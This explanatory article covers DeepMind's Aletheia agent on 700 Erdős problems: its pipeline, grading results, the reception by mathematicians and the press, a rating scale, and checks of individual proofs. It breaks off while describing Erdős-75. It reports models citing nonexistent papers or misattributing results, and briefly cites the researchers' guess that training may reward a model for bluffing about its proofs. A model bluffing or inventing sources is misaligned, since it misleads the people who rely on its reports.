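# How mathematicians and the press received the Erdős results of Google DeepMind's Aletheia

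## What Aletheia did with 700 Erdős problems

Aletheia is an AI agent for mathematical research that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind built on its Gemini language models. In December 2025, DeepMind's researchers ran it on 700 problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) had posed and that a website listed as open. After several weeks of checking, they reported that 13 answers correctly addressed the question Erdős had meant, and that four of these appeared to be new. The reports came out between the end of January and 11 February 2026, and mathematicians and journalists in several countries drew rather different conclusions from the same figures.

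### Erdős, Bloom's website and the word "open"

Erdős lived out of a suitcase, stayed with friends and scattered problems through his papers and letters. He often offered his own money to the first solver, from a token 10 or 25 dollars to thousands for problems he thought hard or important. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), nobody had gathered all these problems in one place before Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began a list for his own use in early 2023. He found it hard to keep track of which problems were already solved. He put the list online as ErdosProblems.com, and where Erdős's wording was unclear, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the problem. He hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult, interesting ones.

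When the DeepMind team wrote up its results, the site listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them with known solutions. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which draws on the site's public database, reports 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved, as of 17 October 2026. The problems range from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

The site labels an unsolved problem "Open". *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the case study that describes the December run, defines this roughly as meaning that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. It takes the definition from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by OpenAI. The label does not mean that specialists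 have tried the problem and failed. Bloom warns on his own pages that there may be literature he does not know about.

An episode in October 2025 had shown how easily people misread the label. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, it began one evening when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from academia to work for OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

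The mistake was in the announcement. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted about problem 339 on 12 October, presenting it as a feat of literature search and putting "solved" in inverted commas. Sellke followed with ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which, unlike Sellke's wording, was inaccurate. Nusca (2025) recorded the replies in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that open, on his site, only meant "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote, "This is embarrassing." The post came down and OpenAI staff apologised.

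Six weeks later Hassabis's laboratory started work on the same list. By then the site was drawing far more attention, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, later set up a public wiki to track AI's contributions to the problems. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column between October and mid-February 2026, most of them by finding old papers.

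### How Aletheia works

A language model can produce something that looks like a proof for almost any problem. Judging the proof is harder, because few people are competent to judge any given one and even they need a lot of time. Feng and colleagues concluded that their team could not read answers to all 700 problems, so they needed a machine to throw out most of the bad answers first.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, the general paper on the agent, describe three components, each of which makes its own calls to a Gemini model. A flowchart in Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, DeepMind's blog post on the work, gives the route between them:

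1. The Generator writes a candidate solution.
2. The Verifier reads it and returns one of three verdicts: correct, in need of minor fixes, or critically flawed.
3. A correct solution goes out as the final answer. The Reviser amends one that needs minor fixes and sends it back to the Verifier. A critically flawed one goes in the bin, and the Generator starts again.
4. The cycle stops when the Verifier approves a solution or when the attempts reach a preset limit. Aletheia can therefore finish without an answer, and often does.

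The DeepMind researchers observed that a model is better at catching its own mistakes when it is given the finished proof separately from the long reasoning that produced it. They guess that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may act as misleading support for a wrong conclusion. They did not settle which explanation is right, and built the separate Verifier because it worked.

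Aletheia carries out this whole cycle in ordinary mathematical prose. The main alternative is Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, and Feng and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on it. First, only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a prover confined to it has few known theorems to build on. Second, a formal check confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Many Erdős problems are open-ended or easy to misread, so an expert still has to decide whether the written statement is the right one. Without formal checking, the Verifier's approval is a model's judgment and doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct.

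Aletheia also searches the web. Without search, the underlying model tended to cite papers that do not exist. Feng and colleagues found that search, combined with training in how to use it, eliminated most of the invented papers, but the model then made a subtler error, citing real papers for results they do not contain. This matters for Erdős problems because an answer may rest entirely on one theorem from someone else's paper.

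How well the Verifier filters out wrong answers depends heavily on the problems. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those answers were right. The Verifier did much worse on the Erdős problems.

### From 700 problems to 13

Between 2 and 9 December 2025 the team gave Aletheia the 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked "Open". The agent ran on a November 2025 version of Gemini 3, which the team later described as substantially weaker than the version they had by January. They did not give it the definitions and conventions from Bloom's site, which caused them a lot of work afterwards.

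Aletheia returned candidate solutions, meaning answers that the Verifier had passed as possibly correct, for 212 of the problems. Human graders had nothing to review for the other 488. The Verifier may have rejected some good arguments, but it is impossible to tell how many from the published counts.

Mathematicians on the project then read the 212 candidates in two stages. Most of the first readers were not specialists in the area of the problem they were checking, and they worked fast, accepting that some of their judgements would be noisy. They had essentially finished by 21 December, leaving 27 candidates for a smaller core of specialists. The specialists checked these carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new.

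The final grading covers all 212. The team marked 12 answers as ambiguous, for instance because the question itself was open-ended, which leaves 200 with a definite verdict. Of those 200:

- 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.
- 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, that is, valid for some reading of the problem as worded.
- 13 of the 63 (6.5% of the 200) were meaningfully correct, because they also answered the question that Erdős had intended, either with an argument of their own or by pointing to a published one.

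The remaining 50 answers were mathematically correct but did not solve the intended problems. Many solved a trivial problem that fit the wording. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these failures to mathematical conventions. For example, the "convolution" of sequences f and g can mean additive convolution, which sums the products f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, or Dirichlet convolution, which sums the same products over all pairs with ab = n. A question about additive convolution can become a completely different question if the reader assumes the Dirichlet kind, and Aletheia was not told which to assume. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had misstated or omitted a condition.

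The shortlist of 27 does not match any category in this grading. At least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers never got onto it, presumably because the first readers could already see that they missed the point of the question. Closer study then eliminated 14 of the shortlisted answers, leaving 13. Feng and colleagues do not account for the 14 individually, but they write that the number of meaningfully correct answers was substantially higher before the last and longest step, in which the team searched for earlier publications and asked whether each answer addressed the intended problem. Among the answers eliminated in this step was a correct solution to Erdős-75, a problem that Erdős himself had misstated in one of his papers.

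The Verifier did much worse on the Erdős problems than on the exercises. More than four in five of the answers it passed on the exercises were right, compared with fewer than one in three here, even by the lenient standard that counts misread questions as correct. The weaker Gemini version may explain part of the difference, and the difficulty of the material surely explains some more. The Verifier still saved the graders work, since they had 212 answers to read instead of one for every problem.

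The team graded its own system's answers. Feng and colleagues concede that such grading is slightly subjective even among experts, and they counted some answers with minor inaccuracies as correct. But they published the failures as well as the successes, and gave them prominence on Tao's advice. Most claims about AI and Erdős problems at the time didn't include a failure count.

### The 13 answers, by category

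The team sorted the 13 by how much of each answer already existed in print.

| Category | What Aletheia did | Count | Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known correct solution | 2 | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Found the first known correct solution to one part of a problem with several parts | 2 | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Found a correct solution, which human checkers later located in the literature | 4 | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
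| Literature identification | Found that a published solution already existed | 5 | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The "four" in the headlines combines the autonomous resolutions and the partial solutions. The team claims no novelty for the remaining nine. To distinguish rediscoveries from literature identifications, the researchers checked the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to see whether it had opened the paper or web page with the known solution. This check cannot rule out that the underlying model had learned the solution in training.

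The table follows the version of the case study dated 5 February 2026. The first version counted Erdős-935 among the partial solutions, for a total of five new results. Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, then pointed out that he had posted the same construction there in November, under a nearly identical problem, and the team moved 935 to the rediscoveries. Before publication, the count of new solutions had been as high as nine.

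Feng and colleagues also tested how much of this depended on the cycle of generating, verifying and revising. They gave the same 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think, the reasoning system on which Aletheia is built, with the same underlying model and about twice as much computation per problem. Deep Think solved eight. The comparison favours Aletheia, because the researchers chose the 13 problems for Aletheia's success on them. Deep Think missed problems 591, 705, 992, 1040 and 1105, four of which are literature identifications. It solved three of the four problems for which Aletheia had found new solutions, so on this small sample Aletheia's advantage lay mostly in locating and applying published work.

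### When the results came out

The first publications appeared at the end of January 2026. In *Irrationality of rapidly converging series*, Barreto, Kang and colleagues (2026) extended Aletheia's solution of Erdős-1051, which asks whether the infinite sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational when the whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … grow extremely fast. Aletheia had proved that it must, and human mathematicians working with both Aletheia and Deep Think generalized the result. The case study on all 700 problems, by 24 authors from DeepMind and several universities, appeared at about the same time.

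The team held back its results until it had checked them all, and others released theirs in the meantime. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that in January OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, translated them into Lean. By the time the case study came out, others had independently obtained five of Aletheia's 13 answers (to problems 333, 397, 591, 652 and 659).

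The general paper on Aletheia followed in February, and on 11 February DeepMind published the blog post by Luong and Mirrokni. The post lists the Erdős work among many achievements in mathematics, physics and computer science. It mentions the 700 problems, "autonomous solutions to four open questions" and the follow-up paper on Erdős-1051. It omits the 137 flawed answers, the 50 that solved the wrong problem and the number 13, which were available in the papers.

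## What the authors said about their own results

About a week before DeepMind's blog post, Feng and colleagues published a case study that included the figures the post left out. They wrote that the 13 problems had stayed open because few people had paid attention to them, and that the new solutions were mathematically minor. Much of the later commentary repeats these judgements.

### Obscurity and difficulty

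Feng and colleagues attribute the "Open" status of the problems Aletheia resolved to "obscurity rather than difficulty".

Their evidence is that answers kept turning up where nobody had looked. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answered Erdős-1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that it was an Erdős problem. Erdős-397, which dates from 1980, is nearly identical to a question on China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils. Even Erdős-652, one of the two problems Aletheia resolved in full, follows immediately from results already in print.

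In the authors' experience, mathematicians today very rarely prove something that is already in the literature, yet this kept happening with AI solutions to Erdős problems. They think the reason is that these solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a human had found them. They also find it plausible that people discovered all the remaining "new" solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and never published them because they didn't seem important enough. This is hard to test, because unpublished arguments leave no record in the literature. But every time the team lowered its count of new solutions, it was because of a closer look at earlier literature and not an error in a proof, which is at least consistent with their view.

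The team's experts thought that none of the four solutions that survived would make a research paper by itself, and that some are student exercises for anyone who knows the existing results. The team writes that the right expert could have "easily dispatched" any of the open questions Aletheia answered, except perhaps Erdős-1051, which it calls a "slightly non-trivial" problem of mild wider interest. Aletheia's proof of Erdős-1051 sets aside the early terms of the series and applies a known criterion of the mathematician Kurt Mahler to the rest. The idea is classical, though the team found no earlier human argument that the proof seemed to follow.

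The remark about the right expert is a judgement that nobody tested by giving the problems to experts. It plays down the results, but it also suggests where AI could help, because expert time is scarce. Feng and colleagues point out this scarcity straight afterwards, and their general paper on Aletheia treats it as one opening for AI, alongside AI's unusual breadth of knowledge. Many open questions could probably be solved with existing techniques and stay open because the right people never get round to them. An agent that can attempt 700 problems in a week can work on such questions without anyone first deciding which ones deserve the effort.

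The case study's claim about obscurity covers only the problems that Aletheia resolved, not the hundreds on which it failed, some of which are famous and hard. In the general paper, Feng and colleagues write more loosely that "many open Erdős problems" remained unresolved through obscurity. That may well be true, but 13 successes out of 700 attempts are weak evidence for it.

### Why they printed the failures

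Terence Tao advised the team to present the failure figures prominently, for transparency. Feng and colleagues also used the figures to challenge the common claim that AI is "accelerating science", though they note that Tao's comments had a different context.

People usually support the claim that AI is accelerating science, the authors write, with examples in which an AI did a task faster than a human would have. These examples may be accurate, they say, but nobody subtracts the time spent on other cases: reading wrong proofs, tracking down subtle errors that an AI introduced, and searching the literature to find out whether a correct proof was someone else's. Aletheia's week of computation led to several weeks of this work for mathematicians. The authors take no position on whether AI is accelerating science, and they expect the balance between time saved and time spent to improve.

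Their own figures can't settle the question either, because they don't include how long it took to find the flaws. Of the 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed, but a flawed proof that a mathematician can reject in five minutes takes up far less time than one that survives until the final round.

In the general paper, Feng and colleagues explain why they think exaggeration spreads so easily in this field. Only a handful of people can judge a solution to a typical research problem, and journals often take more than a year to review one. Claims about AI therefore reach the public first through social media, where almost nobody can check them. Companies have a reason to overstate what their systems can do, and mathematicians now do too, because crediting an AI with part of their work brings them attention that the work alone would not. The team included both company employees and university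 mathematicians, so they had both incentives to exaggerate, which makes their low opinion of their own Erdős results easier to believe.

Tao made the general complaint himself later in the year, in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper by Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) that introduces a test built from unsolved Erdős problems). He also complained that laboratories often leave out the cost of their attempts, the amount of human guidance, and how much of a solution already existed in print. The Aletheia case study does well on failures and reasonably well on guidance, because the team promised to release the agent's unedited outputs. The team admitted that it could not be sure about prior literature.

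### Subconscious plagiarism

An AI may absorb an argument during training and later reproduce it without crediting the source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". The team's search of Aletheia's logs would not have revealed the source, whether it was the original paper or a later text that repeated the argument.

Formal checking in Lean does not help with the two things that caused the team the most trouble, finding earlier solutions and working out what Erdős had meant. A correct proof passes Lean's check even if it is copied or solves a misread version of the problem.

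There is a wide middle ground between copying and originality. Kevin Barreto, one of the case study's authors, had also helped obtain solutions to Erdős problems 205, 401, 728 and 729 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. He stresses that these solutions closely follow earlier human arguments, three of them apparently inspired by the number theorist Carl Pomerance's work. Nobody had solved those problems before, so this isn't plagiarism in the ordinary sense. Adamczewski and Bloom note that recombining known techniques can be legitimate research, and that it is often hard to tell where a given solution falls between the two.

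Humans wrote the papers partly because of worries about credit. Feng and colleagues hold that mathematics papers should always have human authors, even when an AI produced all the mathematics correctly. They argue that an author is responsible for both the proofs and the attributions, and that only a person can take on that responsibility. So the team rewrote Aletheia's solutions for the case study, trimming wordy prose and correcting small inaccuracies but keeping the core logic. OpenAI took another view a few months later, in May 2026, when it published an AI proof about a famous Erdős problem with "OpenAI" as the only author, as Quanta Magazine noted.

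### A scale for AI mathematics

In the general paper, Feng and colleagues propose a rating scheme for reporting results of this kind. They drew it up after consulting mathematicians outside the project, who mainly asked for openness about what the AI had done and how much the result mattered. They borrowed the idea from the levels engineers use to rate how much a car drives itself, but they use two scales, one for how much the AI did alone and one for the importance of the result, because an AI can prove something trivial entirely alone or make a small contribution to something important.

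The autonomy axis has three grades. H means the work was primarily human, and the AI handled tasks such as literature searches or routine proofs that the human author could have supplied. C means that the human and the AI both made essential contributions. A means that the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention, although a human may have posed the question. The significance axis runs from 0 to 4, and the team placed its own results on it as follows.

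| Significance | Criterion | Results, with autonomy grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | Erdős-652, 654 and 1040 (A) |
| 1, minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional research paper | Erdős-1051 (A) |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a research journal in good standing | Eigenweights (A); generalized Erdős-1051, independence polynomials (C); arithmetic volumes, complexity bounds (H) |
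| 3, major advance | Published in one of the top five general mathematics journals | None |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Of importance to a generation, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

The team rated all four Erdős solutions at the two lowest levels of significance. (The text of the February version also put Erdős-935 at A0, apparently a leftover from before the team reclassified it.) Aletheia's best autonomous result, unrelated to the Erdős problems, was a calculation of "eigenweights", constants that arise in arithmetic geometry. The agent used methods from another field that were unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the question.

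Erdős-1051 appears twice, at level 1 and at level 2. The level 1 entry is for the original problem, about sums of 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁), which Aletheia solved without help. The level 2 entry is for a generalization that humans and AI developed together. Human mathematicians first proved a version with longer products in the denominator, then asked Gemini Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". It proposed raising the factors to various powers and gave a heuristic argument but no rigorous proof. The mathematicians weakened the theorem's assumptions further, wrote the full proof and found examples showing that the result could not be improved. The team recorded the exchange on what it calls a human-AI interaction card, a short table of who contributed which step, and suggests that other researchers do something similar.

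The scheme has weaknesses, and its designers acknowledge one of them. Level 2 covers almost everything that professional mathematicians publish, from the very minor to the extremely influential, because the team wanted to avoid ranking human work. They warn the public not to take a rating of A2 or C2 to mean that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. The level 2 papers had also only been submitted at that stage, so no journal had yet confirmed the rating. Grade A covers only how a proof was produced, not how people found out that it was right. Aletheia wrote its solution to Erdős-652 without help, but mathematicians had to pick it out from 212 solutions. The word "semi-autonomous" in the case study's title describes the whole exercise more fairly.

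### The blog post and the announcements

Thang Luong was a principal investigator on the case study and co-wrote the blog post of 11 February, but the two texts differ a good deal in tone. In the post, Luong and Mirrokni write, "We are witnessing a fundamental shift in the scientific workflow", and call Gemini a "force multiplier" for human intellect. In the general paper, Feng, Luong and their colleagues write that AI's impact on pure mathematics has so far been limited, "hype notwithstanding".

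Some of this is the normal difference between a company blog and a research paper. The post also covers physics, economics and computer science, where the evidence is separate. But two of its claims about the technology go beyond what the papers support. Luong and Mirrokni say that web search prevents spurious citations and computational inaccuracies. According to Feng and colleagues, search reduced the number of invented papers, but the model still made false claims about real ones, and giving it the programming language Python barely reduced its errors in calculation. Luong and Mirrokni also describe Gemini as "handling knowledge retrieval and rigorous verification" so that scientists can concentrate on ideas. On the Erdős problems, the mathematicians spent weeks on retrieval and verification themselves.

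The post presents the importance of the Erdős results fairly. It reproduces the rating table, which puts three of the four solutions in the lowest category, and its authors state that they claim no results at level 3 or 4. It describes the four problems as open questions "listed there", meaning in Bloom's database, which is more careful wording than in the OpenAI post that caused such trouble in October.

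Luong also announced the work in two posts on X. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, a discussion thread among Lean users, Asher (2026) linked on 31 January to the first post and to the paper reporting the success on Erdős-1051. He took the team to be claiming "many other open results and beyond". On 3 February, another user added Luong's second post and the case study, which counted the failures.

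When Feng and colleagues revised the general paper in March, its emphasis moved slightly closer to the blog's. They opened their list of milestones with "multiple publication-grade papers" and added a strong performance on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had assembled to test AI. The February version had praised the ability to generate "correct results" without human intervention, and the revision changed this to "advanced results". The ratings of the Erdős solutions did not change.

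### Was AI only picking the easy problems?

Feng and colleagues concluded that there was "low-hanging fruit among the Erdős problems" and that AI could now solve some of these easier problems. Readers could easily mistake this for the stronger claim that AI could solve only the easy ones, which was shown to be false in less than four months.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. Some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways, so a grid contains many pairs of points at the corresponding distance. Rescaling the grid to make that distance 1 gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant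 C. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, so the count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

The model proved that one can. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ = 0.014 works. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, with a and b whole numbers and i the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length 1. It used deep results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

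This problem was well known. OpenAI quotes Noga Alon of Princeton University, who believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. According to Quanta Magazine, the Fields medalist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and that "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that". The *Annals* is one of the five journals that define level 3 on DeepMind's scale. In February, Feng and colleagues had written that they knew of no autonomous result near that standard. Judging by Gowers's comment, this was true until May.

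Tao's complaint also applies to OpenAI's announcement. The company found the proof while testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but the announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of failures. The result therefore establishes what the best AI could do, but not how often it could do it.

In August Quanta Magazine offered three reasons why AI was solving Erdős problems in particular. Most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have had more success than in other areas. They also vary enormously in difficulty and importance, which suits AI because its abilities are just as uneven. And Bloom's website had collected them all, so laboratories could use them as a benchmark. On this account, the easy problems solved in January and the hard one solved in May came from the same list, and it took a stronger system to solve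 the hard one.

Bloom's own assessment supports the authors' description of most of the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and could be solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make an exception for several, most notably the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183, which were all famous in their fields and the subject of numerous earlier papers. Their new test uses 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as the most interesting and difficult of those still open. With a budget of 300 dollars per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other systems solved none. The selection partly explains the low scores, since it excludes problems AI had already solved, and the test accepts only proofs written in Lean. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the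 Riemann hypothesis that was found with the company's model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the hypothesis as having long been the most prominent open question in mathematics.

What another model did with the unit distance problem does not change the verdict on Aletheia's 13 answers, and Erdős-397 is still close to an olympiad question. Feng and colleagues assessed the output of one agent that ran for one week in December 2025 on a model they already considered outdated. When they wrote that their results did not indicate that AI "has matched, or will match" human mathematicians, they were describing the limits of their evidence, not predicting that AI would fail to do so.

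They thought it inevitable that AI would play a growing role in mathematical research, which has already come true. They also expected AI to become a tool that "enhances rather than replaces mathematicians", but the evidence from the Erdős problems is mixed. Alon, who has solved a few dozen of them, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because there is no point now that AI can do it. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and does mathematics in his spare time, told the same reporter that AI is clearly better at mathematics than he is. He is producing more mathematics than before and enjoying it.

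## How mathematicians checked the individual solutions

Mathematicians had to read the proofs counted in DeepMind's papers one at a time. Four of the proofs show why finding the mathematical errors was the easier part of the work.

### Erdős-1051: an irrational sum

In a problem book of 1980, Erdős and the American mathematician Ronald Graham asked about sums of the form

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

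where a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … are whole numbers. They wanted to know whether fast growth of these numbers forces the sum to be irrational, meaning that it does not equal any fraction p/q of whole numbers. The precise condition is that, from some point on, aₙ is larger than c^(2ⁿ) for some fixed c greater than 1. As Barreto and colleagues recount in their follow-up paper, Erdős and Graham thought that this "should be enough", and they knew how to prove the result for sequences that grow faster still.

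Aletheia's proof uses a test for irrationality that mathematicians often credit to Kurt Mahler, although it goes back at least to Joseph Fourier's proof that e is irrational. The test removes the first few terms of the sum and multiplies what remains, called the tail, by a whole number D that cancels the denominators of all the removed terms. If the sum equals a fraction p/q, the result is a positive fraction whose denominator divides q, so it is at least 1/q. The sum is therefore irrational if D times the tail can get as close to zero as one likes.

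For this series, D can be the product a₁a₂…aₙ, and the tail then begins with 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁). If the terms grew perfectly evenly, with aₙ about L^(2ⁿ) for some L greater than 1, D would be about L^(2·2ⁿ), because the exponents 2ⁿ, 2ⁿ⁻¹, 2ⁿ⁻² and so on add up to roughly twice the largest. The tail would be about L^(−3·2ⁿ), because the exponent is 2ⁿ for aₙ and twice that for aₙ₊₁. D times the tail would then be about L^(−2ⁿ), which shrinks to zero as n grows.

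Sequences can grow unevenly, and most of the proof deals with this. Aletheia first dropped enough early terms to make all the others at least 2. This changes the sum by a rational number, so it doesn't affect whether the sum is irrational. Aletheia then assumed that the sum was rational and deduced that no term could exceed a fixed multiple of the product of all the terms before it. This bound rules out sudden jumps and forces the terms to settle into even growth, so the short calculation then gives a contradiction.

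Five mathematicians graded the answer that Aletheia produced in December. Feng and colleagues report that they disagreed about an important deduction, which Aletheia had justified only with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". Four graders thought this was standard enough and accepted the answer, while the fifth thought it was not rigorous and marked the answer incorrect. An internal debate did not settle the matter, so for this problem alone the team published a proof from a later run, which contained only a minor slip over strict inequalities.

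Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, then formalized the solution in Lean, which confirmed that it is correct. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1051*, a page in its public collection of conjectures written in Lean, records both the solution and the formalization.

The authors found this problem mildly interesting because other mathematicians had published on closely related questions without fully answering it. A theorem of Hančl and Tijdeman, for example, covers some of these sums, but only under extra assumptions about which terms divide which and about their relative sizes. Erdős and Graham had also asked for the strongest theorem of this type. Aletheia's proof used estimates as rough as replacing 1.7 by 2, so the mathematicians could see that a weaker condition would be enough.

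The calculation for even growth shows how much weaker the growth condition can be. Suppose that aₙ is about L^(cⁿ), with c in place of 2. D times the first term of the tail is a₁a₂…aₙ₋₁ divided by aₙ₊₁. The exponent in the numerator is about cⁿ/(c − 1) and the exponent in the denominator is cⁿ⁺¹, so the quotient shrinks to zero when c(c − 1) is greater than 1. That happens when c is greater than the golden ratio φ, about 1.618. Barreto and four colleagues proved that φ is also the threshold for uneven growth. If aₙ^(1/φⁿ) tends to infinity, the sum is irrational. But for any number C greater than 1, there is a sequence for which aₙ^(1/φⁿ) tends to C and the sum is rational, so the condition can hardly be weakened further.

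Deep Think first gave only a heuristic argument for the more general version, which has powers in the denominators. Barreto and colleagues credit Deep Think and Aletheia with then proving the result under a stronger growth condition than the final theorem needs. Vjekoslav Kovač, one of the five human authors, was not an author of the case study.

### Erdős-652: circles and a published theorem

One Erdős problem concerns n points in the plane, ranked from fewest to most by the number of different distances from each point to the others. The first point can have just one distance, if all the others lie on a circle around it. For the k-th point, some arrangements keep the number to at most a multiple αₖ of √n, and Erdős asked whether the smallest possible αₖ must grow without limit as k increases.

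Aletheia showed that it must. Its proof uses circles centred on each of the first k points and passing through the other points, with one circle for each distinct distance. Each centre has fewer than αₖ√n distinct distances, so there are fewer than kαₖ√n circles. Each of the remaining n − k points lies on k circles, one around each centre, which gives at least k(n − k) cases of a point lying on a circle.

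János Pach and Micha Sharir had proved in 1998 that n points and m circles produce at most a constant times n^(3/5)m^(4/5) + n + m such cases. Putting in kαₖ√n for m, dividing by n and letting n grow gives

k ≤ C((kαₖ)^(4/5) + 1)

for some constant C. So αₖ must be at least a constant times k^(1/4), which grows without limit. The only idea of Aletheia's own is to draw the circles, and that is a natural thing to do in a problem about distances.

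Aletheia also cited a theorem from a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir that Feng and colleagues could not find, and it gave both exponents as 2/3. The checkers found the 1998 theorem, substituted its exponents, confirmed that the argument still worked and counted the answer as correct. That seems reasonable, but a reader without access to an expert would have been left with a reference to a theorem that apparently doesn't exist.

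While the team was writing, Mehmet Mars Seven announced a solution by GPT-5.2 Pro. That solution relied on a newer theorem, which Surya Mathialagan published in 2021. Bloom's *Erdős Problem #652* gives a stronger bound than Aletheia's, showing that αₖ grows at least as fast as √k. This bound follows immediately from a published result.

### Erdős-397: an olympiad question

The central binomial coefficient of m is the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. The first few are 2, 6, 20, 70, 252 and 924. Erdős and Graham asked whether a product of some of these numbers can equal a product of different ones in only finitely many ways.

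Aletheia answered no by giving infinitely many solutions. For every k from 3 upwards, the coefficients of k, 2k − 2 and 8k² − 8k + 2 have the same product as those of k − 1, 2k and 8k² − 8k + 1. When k = 3, the numbers are 3, 4 and 50 on one side and 2, 6 and 49 on the other. The coefficients of 3 and 4 multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400, and those of 2 and 6 multiply to 6 × 924 = 5,544, which is 3.96 times as much. The coefficient of 50 is exactly 3.96 times that of 49, so the two sides are equal. The general case works in the same way because the coefficient of x is always 2(2x − 1)/x times that of x − 1, and with these choices all the fractions cancel.

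Anyone with school algebra can check this, so correctness was never in question, but credit was harder to assign. After Aletheia's run but before the case study appeared, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle together produced the same counterexample. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397* credits the counterexample to Somani, "using ChatGPT", and substituting k − 1 for a in the formula given there yields Aletheia's. A user called SharkyKesa posted further families of solutions in the comments.

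Then someone noticed that the problem was essentially the third question on the first day of China's 2012 team selection test. One poster on the olympiad forum that reproduces the question complains that it is "too easy". The problem had also come up on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow, where the mathematician Noam Elkies offered another construction. It is unclear whether his argument yields infinitely many solutions, though Bloom believes it can.

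Two models from different companies had found the same family of solutions. The training data for both may have included the olympiad forum, or this may just be the family anyone would find first. Feng and colleagues could have used their internal logs to show that Aletheia had the answer earlier, but they were content to give up priority. They concluded that solving an open Erdős problem can be "completely elementary", and that only expert mathematicians can judge how much a solution matters.

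### Erdős-75: a question that Erdős misstated

Here Aletheia gave a correct proof, but the question was wrong. The problem concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of points with lines joining some of the pairs. The chromatic number of a graph is the number of colours needed to colour its points so that joined points always differ. Erdős asked for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose large finite pieces each contain many points with no two joined. Specifically, for every ε greater than 0, each sufficiently large piece with n points should contain more than n^(1−ε) such points.

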